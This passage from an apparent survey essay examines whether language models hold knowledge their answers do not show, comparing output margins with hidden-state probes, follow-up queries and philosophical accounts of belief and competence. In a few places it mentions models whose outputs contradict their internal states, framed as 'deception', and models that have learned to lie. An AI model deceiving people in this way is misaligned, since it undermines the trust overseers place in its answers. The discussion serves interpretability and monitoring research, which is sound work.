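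Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.84, so its tendency to say Yes is not limited to one set of prompts. Larger models mostly leaned less, and often towards No. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored −0.34. But a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.73, perhaps because its developers built it to reason in writing before answering. Hasan and colleagues recorded answers but not margins, so their results show that models lean towards one answer, but don't establish that a better threshold would correct the errors.

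### Three kinds of failure

When a model's answers are no better than guesses, comparing the margin with a probe helps explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Regime | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the threshold, or use a prompt that has the same effect |
| Concealed | Near guessing | Ranks well | Read the hidden states |
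| Undetected | Near guessing | Near guessing | None of these methods |

A single model can show both miscalibration and concealment. On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, but a small concealed part accounts for the 0.076.

Two of the remedies need qualification. Villuri and colleagues hold that nothing works in the concealed regime without internal access. But the margin compares only two tokens, and an evaluator might still find the answer in other logits or by asking a different question. In the undetected regime, a linear probe's failure to find the answer does not prove that the model lacks it.

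To check that their method could report a negative result, they built a task in which the wording of a conclusion doesn't reveal whether it is true. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model then judges whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. Every false position is the true end point of another ant with the same number of moves, so telling true statements from false ones requires following the path. A probe given only the statements scored exactly 0.500.

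Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. The researchers class this case as undetected. A larger 1.7-billion-parameter model was miscalibrated on the maze task. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

On paths of two or three moves, Qwen3-0.6B's margin scored 0.587 and the probe scored 0.704, which counts against the view that outputs show nearly all of what a model has computed. The difference of 0.118 is larger than any on the logic task, and the margin's advantage over guessing is less than half the probe's. Villuri and colleagues leave out this difference when they give the range of the concealed part as 0.008 to 0.076. The larger difference here suggests that outputs may miss more when a model has only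 partly worked something out.

Another failure fits none of the three regimes. In some prompts, the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters.

Moving the threshold can't fix this, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. Reversing the sign of the margin would turn an AUC of 0.03 into 0.97, but an evaluator needs some labelled questions to discover that the sign is wrong. The information was therefore in the outputs, but the standard correction did not recover it.

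### The reply: an offset cannot change a ranking

Researchers who believe in hidden knowledge can answer that their best evidence never depended on a threshold. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with scores based on token probabilities, and ranked answers within each question. Suppose S(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, and a constant b shifts every score. Then

S(q, a) + b > S(q, a′) + b exactly when S(q, a) > S(q, a′)

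so the shift cancels and K, their measure of knowledge, stays the same, even if b differs from question to question. A model that leans towards saying "correct" will lean that way for every candidate. This lean can explain why a model gets 50% on a yes-or-no test, but not why a probe's average K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score.

The argument extends to any correction that keeps scores in the same order, because rescaling a single score in this way never changes K. To close the gap, an output-based method has to use something new, such as a combination of several scores or answers to additional questions.

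The reply is sound, and it limits what the logic experiment can prove. Villuri and colleagues found that a threshold explained most of the gap when a small model checked conclusions against premises, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked models to recall obscure facts. Both results can be right, since we can't infer the size of the gap on one task from its size on the other.

### The rejoinder: the probe had training and the outputs did not

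Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions but did not train the three output-based scores. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from having learned which signals are reliable for the task, though it could not have learned the test answers. An output-based method trained on the same labels could have learned this too.

Their appendices contain no comparison of this kind. They report that a probe trained on half the data did almost as well, and that changing the form of the probe's input text made little difference. They do not report training anything on the outputs. Yet under their definition, a trained combination of token probabilities would be one of the external scores the probe must outperform.

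P(True), one of those three scores, might also have done better with a different prompt. The model had to answer "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and the prompt gave no worked examples. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses six examples for the same kind of score. Examples that only moved the threshold would leave K unchanged, but they might also help a model connect the letters with their meanings. The model can't have swapped those meanings throughout, since P(True) beat the other two scores in every test, but using letters may still have lowered its accuracy. Nobody has measured how much of the 40% gap would remain after these changes.

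The objection dates back to some of the earliest work on the subject. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked why probes and outputs disagree. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true or false statements (CREAK). When asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, for example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a probe rated "no" as more likely.

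| Questions | Model | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Some researchers had described such disagreements between output and probe as lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues used "deception" only for cases in which the output was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and they found many of these only on CREAK. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was uncertain, which they called confabulation. On some other questions the output did better than the probe, so averaging the two improved accuracy on SciQ.

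They attributed much of the probe's success to calibration, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The probes were well calibrated, but the outputs often were not. This anticipates the later finding about thresholds, although they did not test whether moving the threshold would help. On CREAK, where GPT-J's outputs were barely better than guessing, they thought better prompts probably existed.

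They also pointed out that a probe learns from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. As a check, they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs. The trained model's outputs beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. This only partly answers the question because training changes the model. The result shows that labelled examples help either method a lot, but not that the original model's outputs already held the information.

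### Asking the model more questions

A fairer test would leave the model unchanged and train two classifiers on the same labels, one using the model's outputs and the other its hidden states. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) did this in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* to predict whether a model's answer is right.

Their method has three steps. The model answers a question, and the researchers then put about 50 yes-or-no follow-ups to it, each in a separate run. Some are relevant, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", while others have no obvious connection with the answer, such as "Do you have a personality?". For each follow-up they record the probability of "yes". Finally, they fit a linear classifier to these numbers:

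score = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ

where z₁ is the probability of "yes" to the first follow-up and β₁ is the weight that the classifier learns for it. They also add the model's stated confidence and, on tasks with fixed options, the probability of each option. The classifier works like a probe, except that its inputs are all outputs of the model.

The competing classifier took the hidden state at the last token as input. The table gives the AUC of each method for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

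| Task | Hidden state, 8B | Follow-ups, 8B | Hidden state, 70B | Follow-ups, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
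| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Follow-ups did much better on the two tasks with open answers, and somewhat better on BoolQ. The hidden state did much better on hate speech at both model sizes, and better on CommonsenseQA for the 8B model. Neither method was much use on WinoGrande. So access to hidden states gave clearly better predictions on some tasks, but not on all of them.

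Follow-up questions may have outperformed the hidden state by so much on open-ended answers partly because the probe was weak. On Natural Questions, a single follow-up asking the 8B model whether its answer was correct had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the hidden state. Orgad and colleagues had found that probes work best at the words that give the answer, but Sam and colleagues read only the last token. A better-placed probe might have closed much of the gap.

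The follow-ups also worked on questions from a different dataset. A classifier trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions scored 0.90 with follow-ups from the 70B model, while the hidden-state version fell to 0.49, no better than guessing. The method does not require access to the model's probabilities, so an evaluator who can see only text could use it. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, estimating the probabilities from repeated samples lowered the AUC on HaluEval by less than 0.02.

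A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is reporting honestly on itself. Sam and colleagues also replaced the follow-ups with unrelated sentences, including one about winds whispering through an ancient forest. The probabilities of "yes" after these sentences still helped predict whether the answer was right, though generally less well. The classifier evidently uses the replies as measurements, regardless of what they mean.

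This study doesn't settle the dispute over hidden knowledge, for two reasons. First, its classifier predicts whether answers to many different questions are right, which it can partly do by recognising hard questions, whereas Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question. Second, the results were much weaker on commercial models. On the two tasks with open answers, follow-ups scored between 0.68 and 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. A more direct test would be to train a classifier that uses follow-up questions to rank Gekhman and colleagues' candidate answers, but nobody in this exchange has done so.

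### How far the evidence reaches

The logic and maze tasks are artificial, the text is all in English, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for natural tasks with less certain labels. They chose one-word answers to make the outputs easy to read. When models wrote out their conclusions instead, simple features of the visible text predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better, so that set-up could not show that either internal states or outputs reveal more.

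Outputs do less well on recorded speech. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five models that accept audio whether speakers in two collections of acted recordings sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and collection, the models' answers were right 47% of the time, while a probe on the same final state that produced the answer was right 75% of the time.

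Peng and Nuchged split this gap in two by training a second classifier on only the logits of the four options. On average, this classifier improves on the model's own answers by about 10 percentage points, which is the part of the gap that better use of those logits can recover. The probe outperforms the classifier by about 18 more points, which make up the unrecoverable part.

How much of the gap between the answers and the probe could be recovered from the logits varied widely. For Qwen2-Audio on one collection, 20 points could be recovered and 6 remained. For Phi-4-MM on the same collection, the answers were right 28% of the time, the best rule using the four logits 35% and the probe 72%. Lowering the score of any option the model favours too often, a correction that needs no labels, improved the answers in all ten combinations, by between 1 and 14 points.

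The logits for the four options are only part of a model's output. The full list of logits would contain nearly everything the probe could read in the final state, but few outside evaluators get that list. Evaluators who see only the probabilities of the four options could recover about a third of the average gap in these speech models, compared with nearly all of it in the 8B model on the logic task.

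## The view that only information the model uses counts as knowledge

Several philosophers think a model knows something only if the model itself uses the information. They reject an assumption that both sides of the argument about probes and margins usually make, that a model knows an answer if somebody can recover it from the hidden states or the outputs. A successful probe may show only that a researcher can learn the answer from the model.

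### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists faced the same problem in the 2000s, when they began training classifiers on brain scans. In a typical experiment, volunteers look at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other while a scanner measures activity in many small blocks of brain tissue. Researchers train a linear classifier on these measurements, just as they train a probe on hidden states. If the classifier can distinguish the two tilts, they often conclude that the scanned part of the brain represents tilt.

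Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that those patterns represent it. In their sense, a representation carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

There is a serious argument for the dictum. The brain has to read its own signals, and a neuron can plausibly do so by adding up weighted inputs, much as a linear classifier does. Anything a linear classifier can read should therefore be available to the brain. Neuroscientists distrust more powerful, non-linear classifiers because they might extract information that the brain could not.

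Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their best evidence comes from vision, where other methods have already shown what many areas do. Most cells in area V5 respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in V1, the primary visual area, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. Classifiers can also miss information that an area does represent. Recordings from single cells in macaques show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but a classifier trained on scans of those areas could not recover this information.

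Linking decoded information to behaviour gives some evidence that the brain uses it, but not enough. In one study, researchers could decode a shape's category from two brain regions, but only one region's decoding results depended on whether the volunteer answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues count this as weak evidence that the brain uses the information in that region. A region can carry information that is merely correlated with what the brain uses.

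Ritchie and colleagues propose to fix this by starting from a psychological theory of how people use the information and testing its detailed predictions. One such theory implies that people decide more slowly about borderline cases. Researchers measured how far each pattern of brain activity lay from a classifier's boundary and found that volunteers responded faster when the distance was greater. Ritchie and colleagues regard results like this as a step forward, but not as proof.

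For a language model the objection takes an exact form, because we know how the last step reads the hidden state. The margin between YES and NO is m = u · h. Suppose a linear probe on the same state has weights w, and split w into a part along u and a part v at right angles to it:

w = a·u + v, where a > 0 and u · v = 0

Now add a small multiple t of v to the hidden state:

change in the probe's score = t (v · v)

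change in the margin = t (u · v) = 0

If v were zero, the probe would rank the questions exactly as the margin does. Any advantage the probe has at the last layer therefore comes from v, which doesn't affect the choice between YES and NO, though it may affect the scores of other words. But what a probe reads at an earlier layer can still change the margin through later layers.

### Four conditions for a belief

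In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) try to state what else an internal state needs to count as a belief. We can infer people's beliefs from the bets they prefer. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it doesn't must think rain more likely. A model can't receive the dollar, but researchers can read and alter everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

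They set four conditions, and a tag can meet each one to varying degrees. The last column applies them to the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained on true and false statements.

| Condition | What it requires | Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tag is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned | Met on the original statements |
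| Coherence | The tags on related or reworded claims fit together | Failed when the statements included negations |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the tag works across subjects | Partly met: the probe worked on a topic it had not seen |
| Use | The model relies on the tag in working out its output | Unknown: a classifier alone cannot show this |

The probes failed on coherence in a simple test. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein had added negations, and accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. This happened even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A tag for truth should flip when "not" makes a true sentence false, so the probes had apparently found some other property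 that goes with truth in statements without negation.

More data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because on settled facts, being true coincides with being easy to verify online and with being something most Westerners believe. Researchers can test a tag for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a tag that marks both "even" and "odd" as true is defective. Coherence alone is still too weak a test, because "most Westerners believe it" is also a fairly coherent property.

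Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject, and the poor transfer between tasks that Orgad and colleagues found suggests something like this. Such a model might still know a great deal, but it would have no single tag for truth that a probe could find.

Whether a model uses a piece of information matters most in deciding whether the model knows it, and is also the hardest thing to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain, who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. But they point out that true beliefs also help a model that is trying to deceive, and its answers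 would look very different from an honest model's.

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model made no use of the right information. A driver who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round, for example, will reliably get lost by using it. The information has to affect behaviour in ways that make sense given its content, but the behaviour need not be successful.

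Yetman is also more optimistic than Ritchie and colleagues about what a simple probe can show. If a small linear probe can read a fact, the argument goes, the much larger network should be able to as well, just as an adult can surely follow scavenger hunt clues that a child can follow. This is reasonable for a probe on an early layer, because most of the network comes after it. The analogy fails at the last layer, where only the fixed weights of the unembedding matrix remain to read the fact.

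### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long accepted that a person may know something and fail to show it. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction in linguistics.

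Infants are a better parallel to a silent model. They drop their toys as though they didn't know that things fall, but in psychologists' puppet shows they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expected the floating object to fall, and their poor motor control had hidden this expectation.

Distinguishing competence from performance can also provide evidence that a creature lacks a competence. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tract is wrong for speech. Researchers removed that obstacle by teaching sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this as a reason to think that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

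Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the idea to language models. To avoid assuming that a model has knowledge in the human sense, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They then describe what can hide it:

- **Extra demands of the test.** Models often do worse when asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences.
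- **Too little computation.** One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step before it answers. Someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big", and the model had to fill the gap. After a few steps it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".
- **Interference.** Small models trained on a kind of clock arithmetic learned a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier went on spoiling the results until further training removed them.

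The small model that answered YES to every logic question fits this pattern well, since the obstacle lay mostly in its lean towards YES.

The phrase "ideal conditions" is the weak point, because with enough imagination one can blame any failure on some obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf limit this by requiring a method that works on new cases, which rules out a table of memorised sums. They also want researchers to look inside the model to check that the supposed obstacle caused the failure. They still urge caution, because a feature that researchers can decode may contribute little to what the network does.

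### What would happen if the model tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, so one right answer in a thousand samples would not be enough.

On this view, what a model knows depends heavily on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin include only the function that turns tokens into logits, which the architecture and weights determine. They treat the prompt and the method of token selection as background conditions, which an evaluator may vary. The cut-off between YES and NO is naturally a background condition too, so the model that always answered YES arguably had some ability to judge the proofs all along. On this definition, further training produces a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original.

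A probe fits neither category. It leaves the weights unchanged, but it bypasses the layers that would have to turn the hidden state into an answer. Harding and Sharadin allow evaluators to define success by what happens inside a model, but the probe is then evidence that the model can represent who makes a bus, which is a different capability from naming the maker when asked.

It is also unclear what trying would mean for a model whose states hold an answer it never gives. The simplest reading is that a model tries whenever someone asks it the question. On that reading, the models in Gekhman and colleagues' study tried each question a thousand times and failed every time on more than half of the questions.

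A stricter reading says that a model tries only if its processing aims at the truth. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) explain why a model's processing might not. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, true or false, so an internal state that helps it predict a common mistake serves the purpose of that training. They think later training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's states a new aim. Gekhman and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, so the explanation that the models were only predicting text is weaker, though it may still explain some errors.

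One could go further and say that the model tries only when the states that rank the right answer help to choose the words. This would preserve the claim that the silent model has the capability, but the test would then exclude little, because almost any stored information would lead to the right answer if the model used it properly.

### Behaviour alone, or storage alone

Some philosophers would avoid these difficulties by tying knowledge to behaviour. To know something is to be disposed to answer and act rightly where it matters. Hofweber and colleagues offer a precise version for belief, which uses only token probabilities. Ask the model whether a claim p is true, add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing (A) and every way of disagreeing (D), and ignore all other replies:

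strength of belief in p = A / (A + D)

If YES and NO are the only replies that count, the probability of YES is above one half whenever the margin is positive. The model that always answered YES would therefore believe, more strongly than not, that a conclusion and its negation both followed from the same premises. Those beliefs are incoherent, even though the model's margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well.

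Hofweber and colleagues call this "revealed belief" and accept that it fails for a model that has learned to lie. It also fails for a model that honestly gives the wrong answer while its hidden states favour the right one, because it counts the model as believing the wrong answer.

Other views require much less than behaviour. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one conception on which a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even one that is never active. Applied to facts, this conception counts stored, accessible information as knowledge.

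Hofweber and colleagues have a good reply. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed by, but the snow doesn't know this. A defender can point to the word "accessible" and say that nothing in the snow can read the tracks. But then the information has to be accessible to the model itself, and showing that a trained probe can extract it is no longer sufficient evidence of knowledge. The view then comes close to requiring that the model use the information.

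### Three cases

Information can be present without coming out, as in an unread library book, a person with a word on the tip of their tongue, or a model that ranks the right answer first but never gives it. The accounts disagree about which of these cases count as knowledge.

| Account | Unread book | Word on the tip of the tongue | Silent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored information is enough | Knows | Knows | Knows |
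| The system must use the information | Doesn't know | Knows | Knows if the ranking affects what it writes |
| Competence | Doesn't know | Knows | Knows if removing an obstacle brings the answer out |
| Would succeed if it tried | Doesn't know | Knows, despite failing now | Depends on what trying means |
| Disposition to answer and act rightly | Doesn't know | Knows | Mostly doesn't know |

An encyclopedia is a problem for the view that storing information is enough for knowledge. If it is carefully written, it is accurate and coherent, and a reader can read every page by the same method, so it meets three of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. It fails only the use condition, because it does not use the information it contains.

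The answer to one question can be a poor guide to what a person knows. Someone who can't produce a word when asked may still reject wrong suggestions, recognise the right word at once and probably remember it later. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from the ability to succeed on a particular attempt, and their account concerns the general ability. For example, a baseball player may be able to hit home runs without being able to hit one on the next pitch. Similarly, the person can generally recall the word even though she can't recall it now.

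The question about the Volvo B58 that Gekhman and colleagues put to Gemma suggests that a model that fails to give the answer only partly resembles a person with the answer on the tip of her tongue. People who believe in hidden knowledge would like the resemblance to be closer. When shown "Volvo Buses", Gemma rated it very likely to be correct, which looks like recognition. But it rated "BMW Group" just as highly and "BMW" almost as highly, and a person with "Volvo" on the tip of her tongue would have rejected both. Only the probe separated the right answers from the wrong ones. In this example the model falls somewhere between the person and a book that merely contains the answer.

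### What each account needs from an experiment

If storing a fact is enough to know it, a probe that works on unseen questions can show that a model knows the fact, provided that the fact came from the model and not from the probe's training or the wording of the question. Such a probe may be all that someone monitoring the model needs, because they can use the fact whether or not the model does.

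Under an account based on dispositions, researchers can test for knowledge without access to hidden states, but they need to ask many more questions. A model that knew who made the B58 should be able to name the company when the question is worded differently, list the B58 among that company's buses and advise an owner where to look for parts. Asking one question a thousand times is a poor substitute for asking varied questions, since it tests the same disposition each time.

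To apply Harding and Sharadin's account, an evaluator must keep the weights fixed and state in advance which prompts and token selection methods give the model a fair try, and how often it must succeed. To credit the model with competence it fails to show, the evaluator must also name the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle is that the better-known BMW B58 engine interferes with the model's recall of the bus. A prompt specifying that the B58 is a bus should then produce "Volvo". If the model names another manufacturer, it begins to look more like Nim than like the infants.

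To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the state that the probe reads and see whether the answer changes to match, for example from "BMW" to "Volvo Buses" and not to nonsense. They should also use probes for other properties to check that they haven't disturbed anything else. An unchanged answer would be less conclusive, because the model may use that state along with another that is enough to produce the same answer. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Removing either one would not have saved the house, although both helped to burn it.

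## Does a probe find the answer or work it out?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can work out an answer itself. When a probe succeeds, the model's hidden state may already contain the answer, or it may contain only the information the probe needed to work it out. Researchers have to rule out the second possibility before they can conclude that the model worked out the answer.

### The prompt already holds the answer

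The copper question shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe finds the answer or works it out. Its premises settle whether the conclusion follows, so a good reasoner can get the verdict from the prompt without the model. In terms of Claude Shannon's mutual information, the prompt already contains the whole bit. The model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more. The same is true of factual questions, because mutual information allows any rule for turning a signal into a guess, including one that already contains the relevant facts.

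Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proved a version of this for BERT and grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is almost certain, then the vectors determine the sentence, so the vectors and the sentence contain exactly the same information about which words are nouns. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that probing may not be well-founded on this measure, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

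Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. They imagine an observer who may use only certain methods of prediction. Write F for that set of methods, such as all linear classifiers, V for the right verdict and h for the hidden state. Then

usable information = H_F(V) − H_F(V | h)

where H_F(V) is the observer's average surprise at the right verdict without the hidden state, and H_F(V | h) is the average surprise with it. In both cases the observer uses the best method in F. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the observer gave to the right verdict.

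Suppose half the conclusions are valid. Without the hidden state, the observer can do no better than give each verdict a probability of 50%, so the surprise is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier that reads the state always gives the right verdict a probability of 90%, the surprise falls to 0.15 bits. The state then holds 0.85 bits of usable information for linear observers.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages hold a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could break the code. They hold almost no usable information for a reader who can't break it. Decryption puts the same information in a form that this reader can use. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create information in Shannon's sense.

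The layers of a language model can do the same for a linear probe. That would explain why probes on Villuri and colleagues' logic task improved so much between the early and middle layers, even though the prompt contained the premises and the conclusion from the start.

The result depends on F, the set of methods the researcher allows for extracting the answer. If F contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon information, and a hidden state can't hold more information about the answer than the prompt does. If F contains other language models, one of them could read the prompt and answer the question itself. So the claim that a hidden state contains an answer is incomplete unless the researcher specifies which methods can be used to read it.

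Pimentel and colleagues object to restricting the probe. They recommend the most accurate probe available because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information, and they see no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it. They prefer to measure how much information BERT's vectors add beyond the word alone. For parts of speech, the vectors gave a higher estimate than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they added at most 12%. The advice is sound for measuring Shannon information, but a researcher who wants to know how much of the task the model did needs a probe that can do little of it alone.

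### What each control rules out

A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using vectors from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

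| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was nearly as accurate on the real task and much worse at memorising random labels, though its 71.2% accuracy on them still shows a lot of memorising. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity, perhaps because probes can identify individual words more easily from the first.

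The control has two weaknesses. First, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated it on a model with random weights, found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially, and concluded that the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. Second, the control needs items that recur, as words do. If every test question is new, no probe of any size can predict its random label, so the control score stays at chance level.

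Testing a probe on new kinds of question protects better against memorising. Azaria and Mitchell withheld a whole topic from their classifier's training, and Villuri and colleagues withheld a whole logical structure. Their probe's AUC was at least 0.90 on each of the 30 structures, so it had not just learned to recognise particular forms of proof. However, this test can't show whether the probe relies on a cue that all the structures share, such as the odd sound of a negated sentence.

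Researchers look for shared cues by giving a classifier less information and measuring how well it still performs. The figures below are for the smallest model on the logic task.

| What the classifier receives | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, full prompt | 0.964 |
| Hidden states, premises taken from another problem | 0.828 |
| Hidden states, premises removed | 0.817 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
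| Vectors from an unrelated text encoder | 0.642 |

The word-overlap score is a text-only baseline that shows how much of the verdict can be predicted from the wording. A probe has to beat it before any of the probe's success can be attributed to the hidden states. As a further check, the researchers tested the probe on 73 invalid conclusions built from almost exactly the same words as the valid ones, and it still scored 0.897.

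The unrelated encoder tests whether any good numerical summary of the text would have done as well. A poor encoder makes this control weak, because every probe looks impressive by comparison. The control is also harder to interpret for factual questions, because an encoder trained on enough text may itself encode some of the facts.

Removing the premises shows how much of the probe's score comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds on its own. The probe scored barely higher with premises from another problem than with none. For conclusions made invalid by negation, it scored 0.933 without any premises.

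The last control concerns the choice of layer. If researchers try all of a model's dozens of layers on the test questions and report the best result, part of the score is luck. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only the training structures. They selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and the AUC stayed within 0.001 of the figure obtained without this precaution. The precaution made no practical difference here, but it can matter a lot when the signal is faint or the dataset is small.

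### An audit of written answers

These controls work well when the answer is a single word. Many studies instead let a model write freely and train a probe to predict whether the result is correct. Villuri and colleagues audited this design by asking models to write the conclusion of each proof. They also trained a classifier on ten surface features of the written answer, such as length, format and completeness, to compare with the probes. They tested both on data that neither had trained on.

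| How answers were marked | AUC of surface features | AUC of hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judged by AI models, strict standard | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judged by AI models, lenient standard | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The last two rows are for the 4B model. Adding hidden states to the surface features did not improve the predictions. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the errors were visible in the text.

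The marking method also mattered. Keyword matching accepted 15.7% of answers, while two AI judges, which agreed almost every time, accepted only 5.5% under the strict standard. A wrong answer can contain the right keywords, so the keyword label partly measures length and wording. Hidden states carry information about both, so a probe can predict the label even if the states hold nothing about whether the reasoning is correct. Testing on new problems doesn't reveal this error, because the same keyword rule marks the new answers.

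Probes that read the hidden state before the model had written anything did no better. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed all of these probes on new data. Villuri and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment can't show whether the hidden states contained relevant information, because anyone could have made the same predictions from the text.

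### Familiarity and difficulty can look like truth

Even a probe that predicts correctness better than the model's text does may be detecting something that only tends to accompany truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it learned. For example, a model that completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago" is correct. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong but draws on the same strong association between Obama and the city. A model that gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston is guessing.

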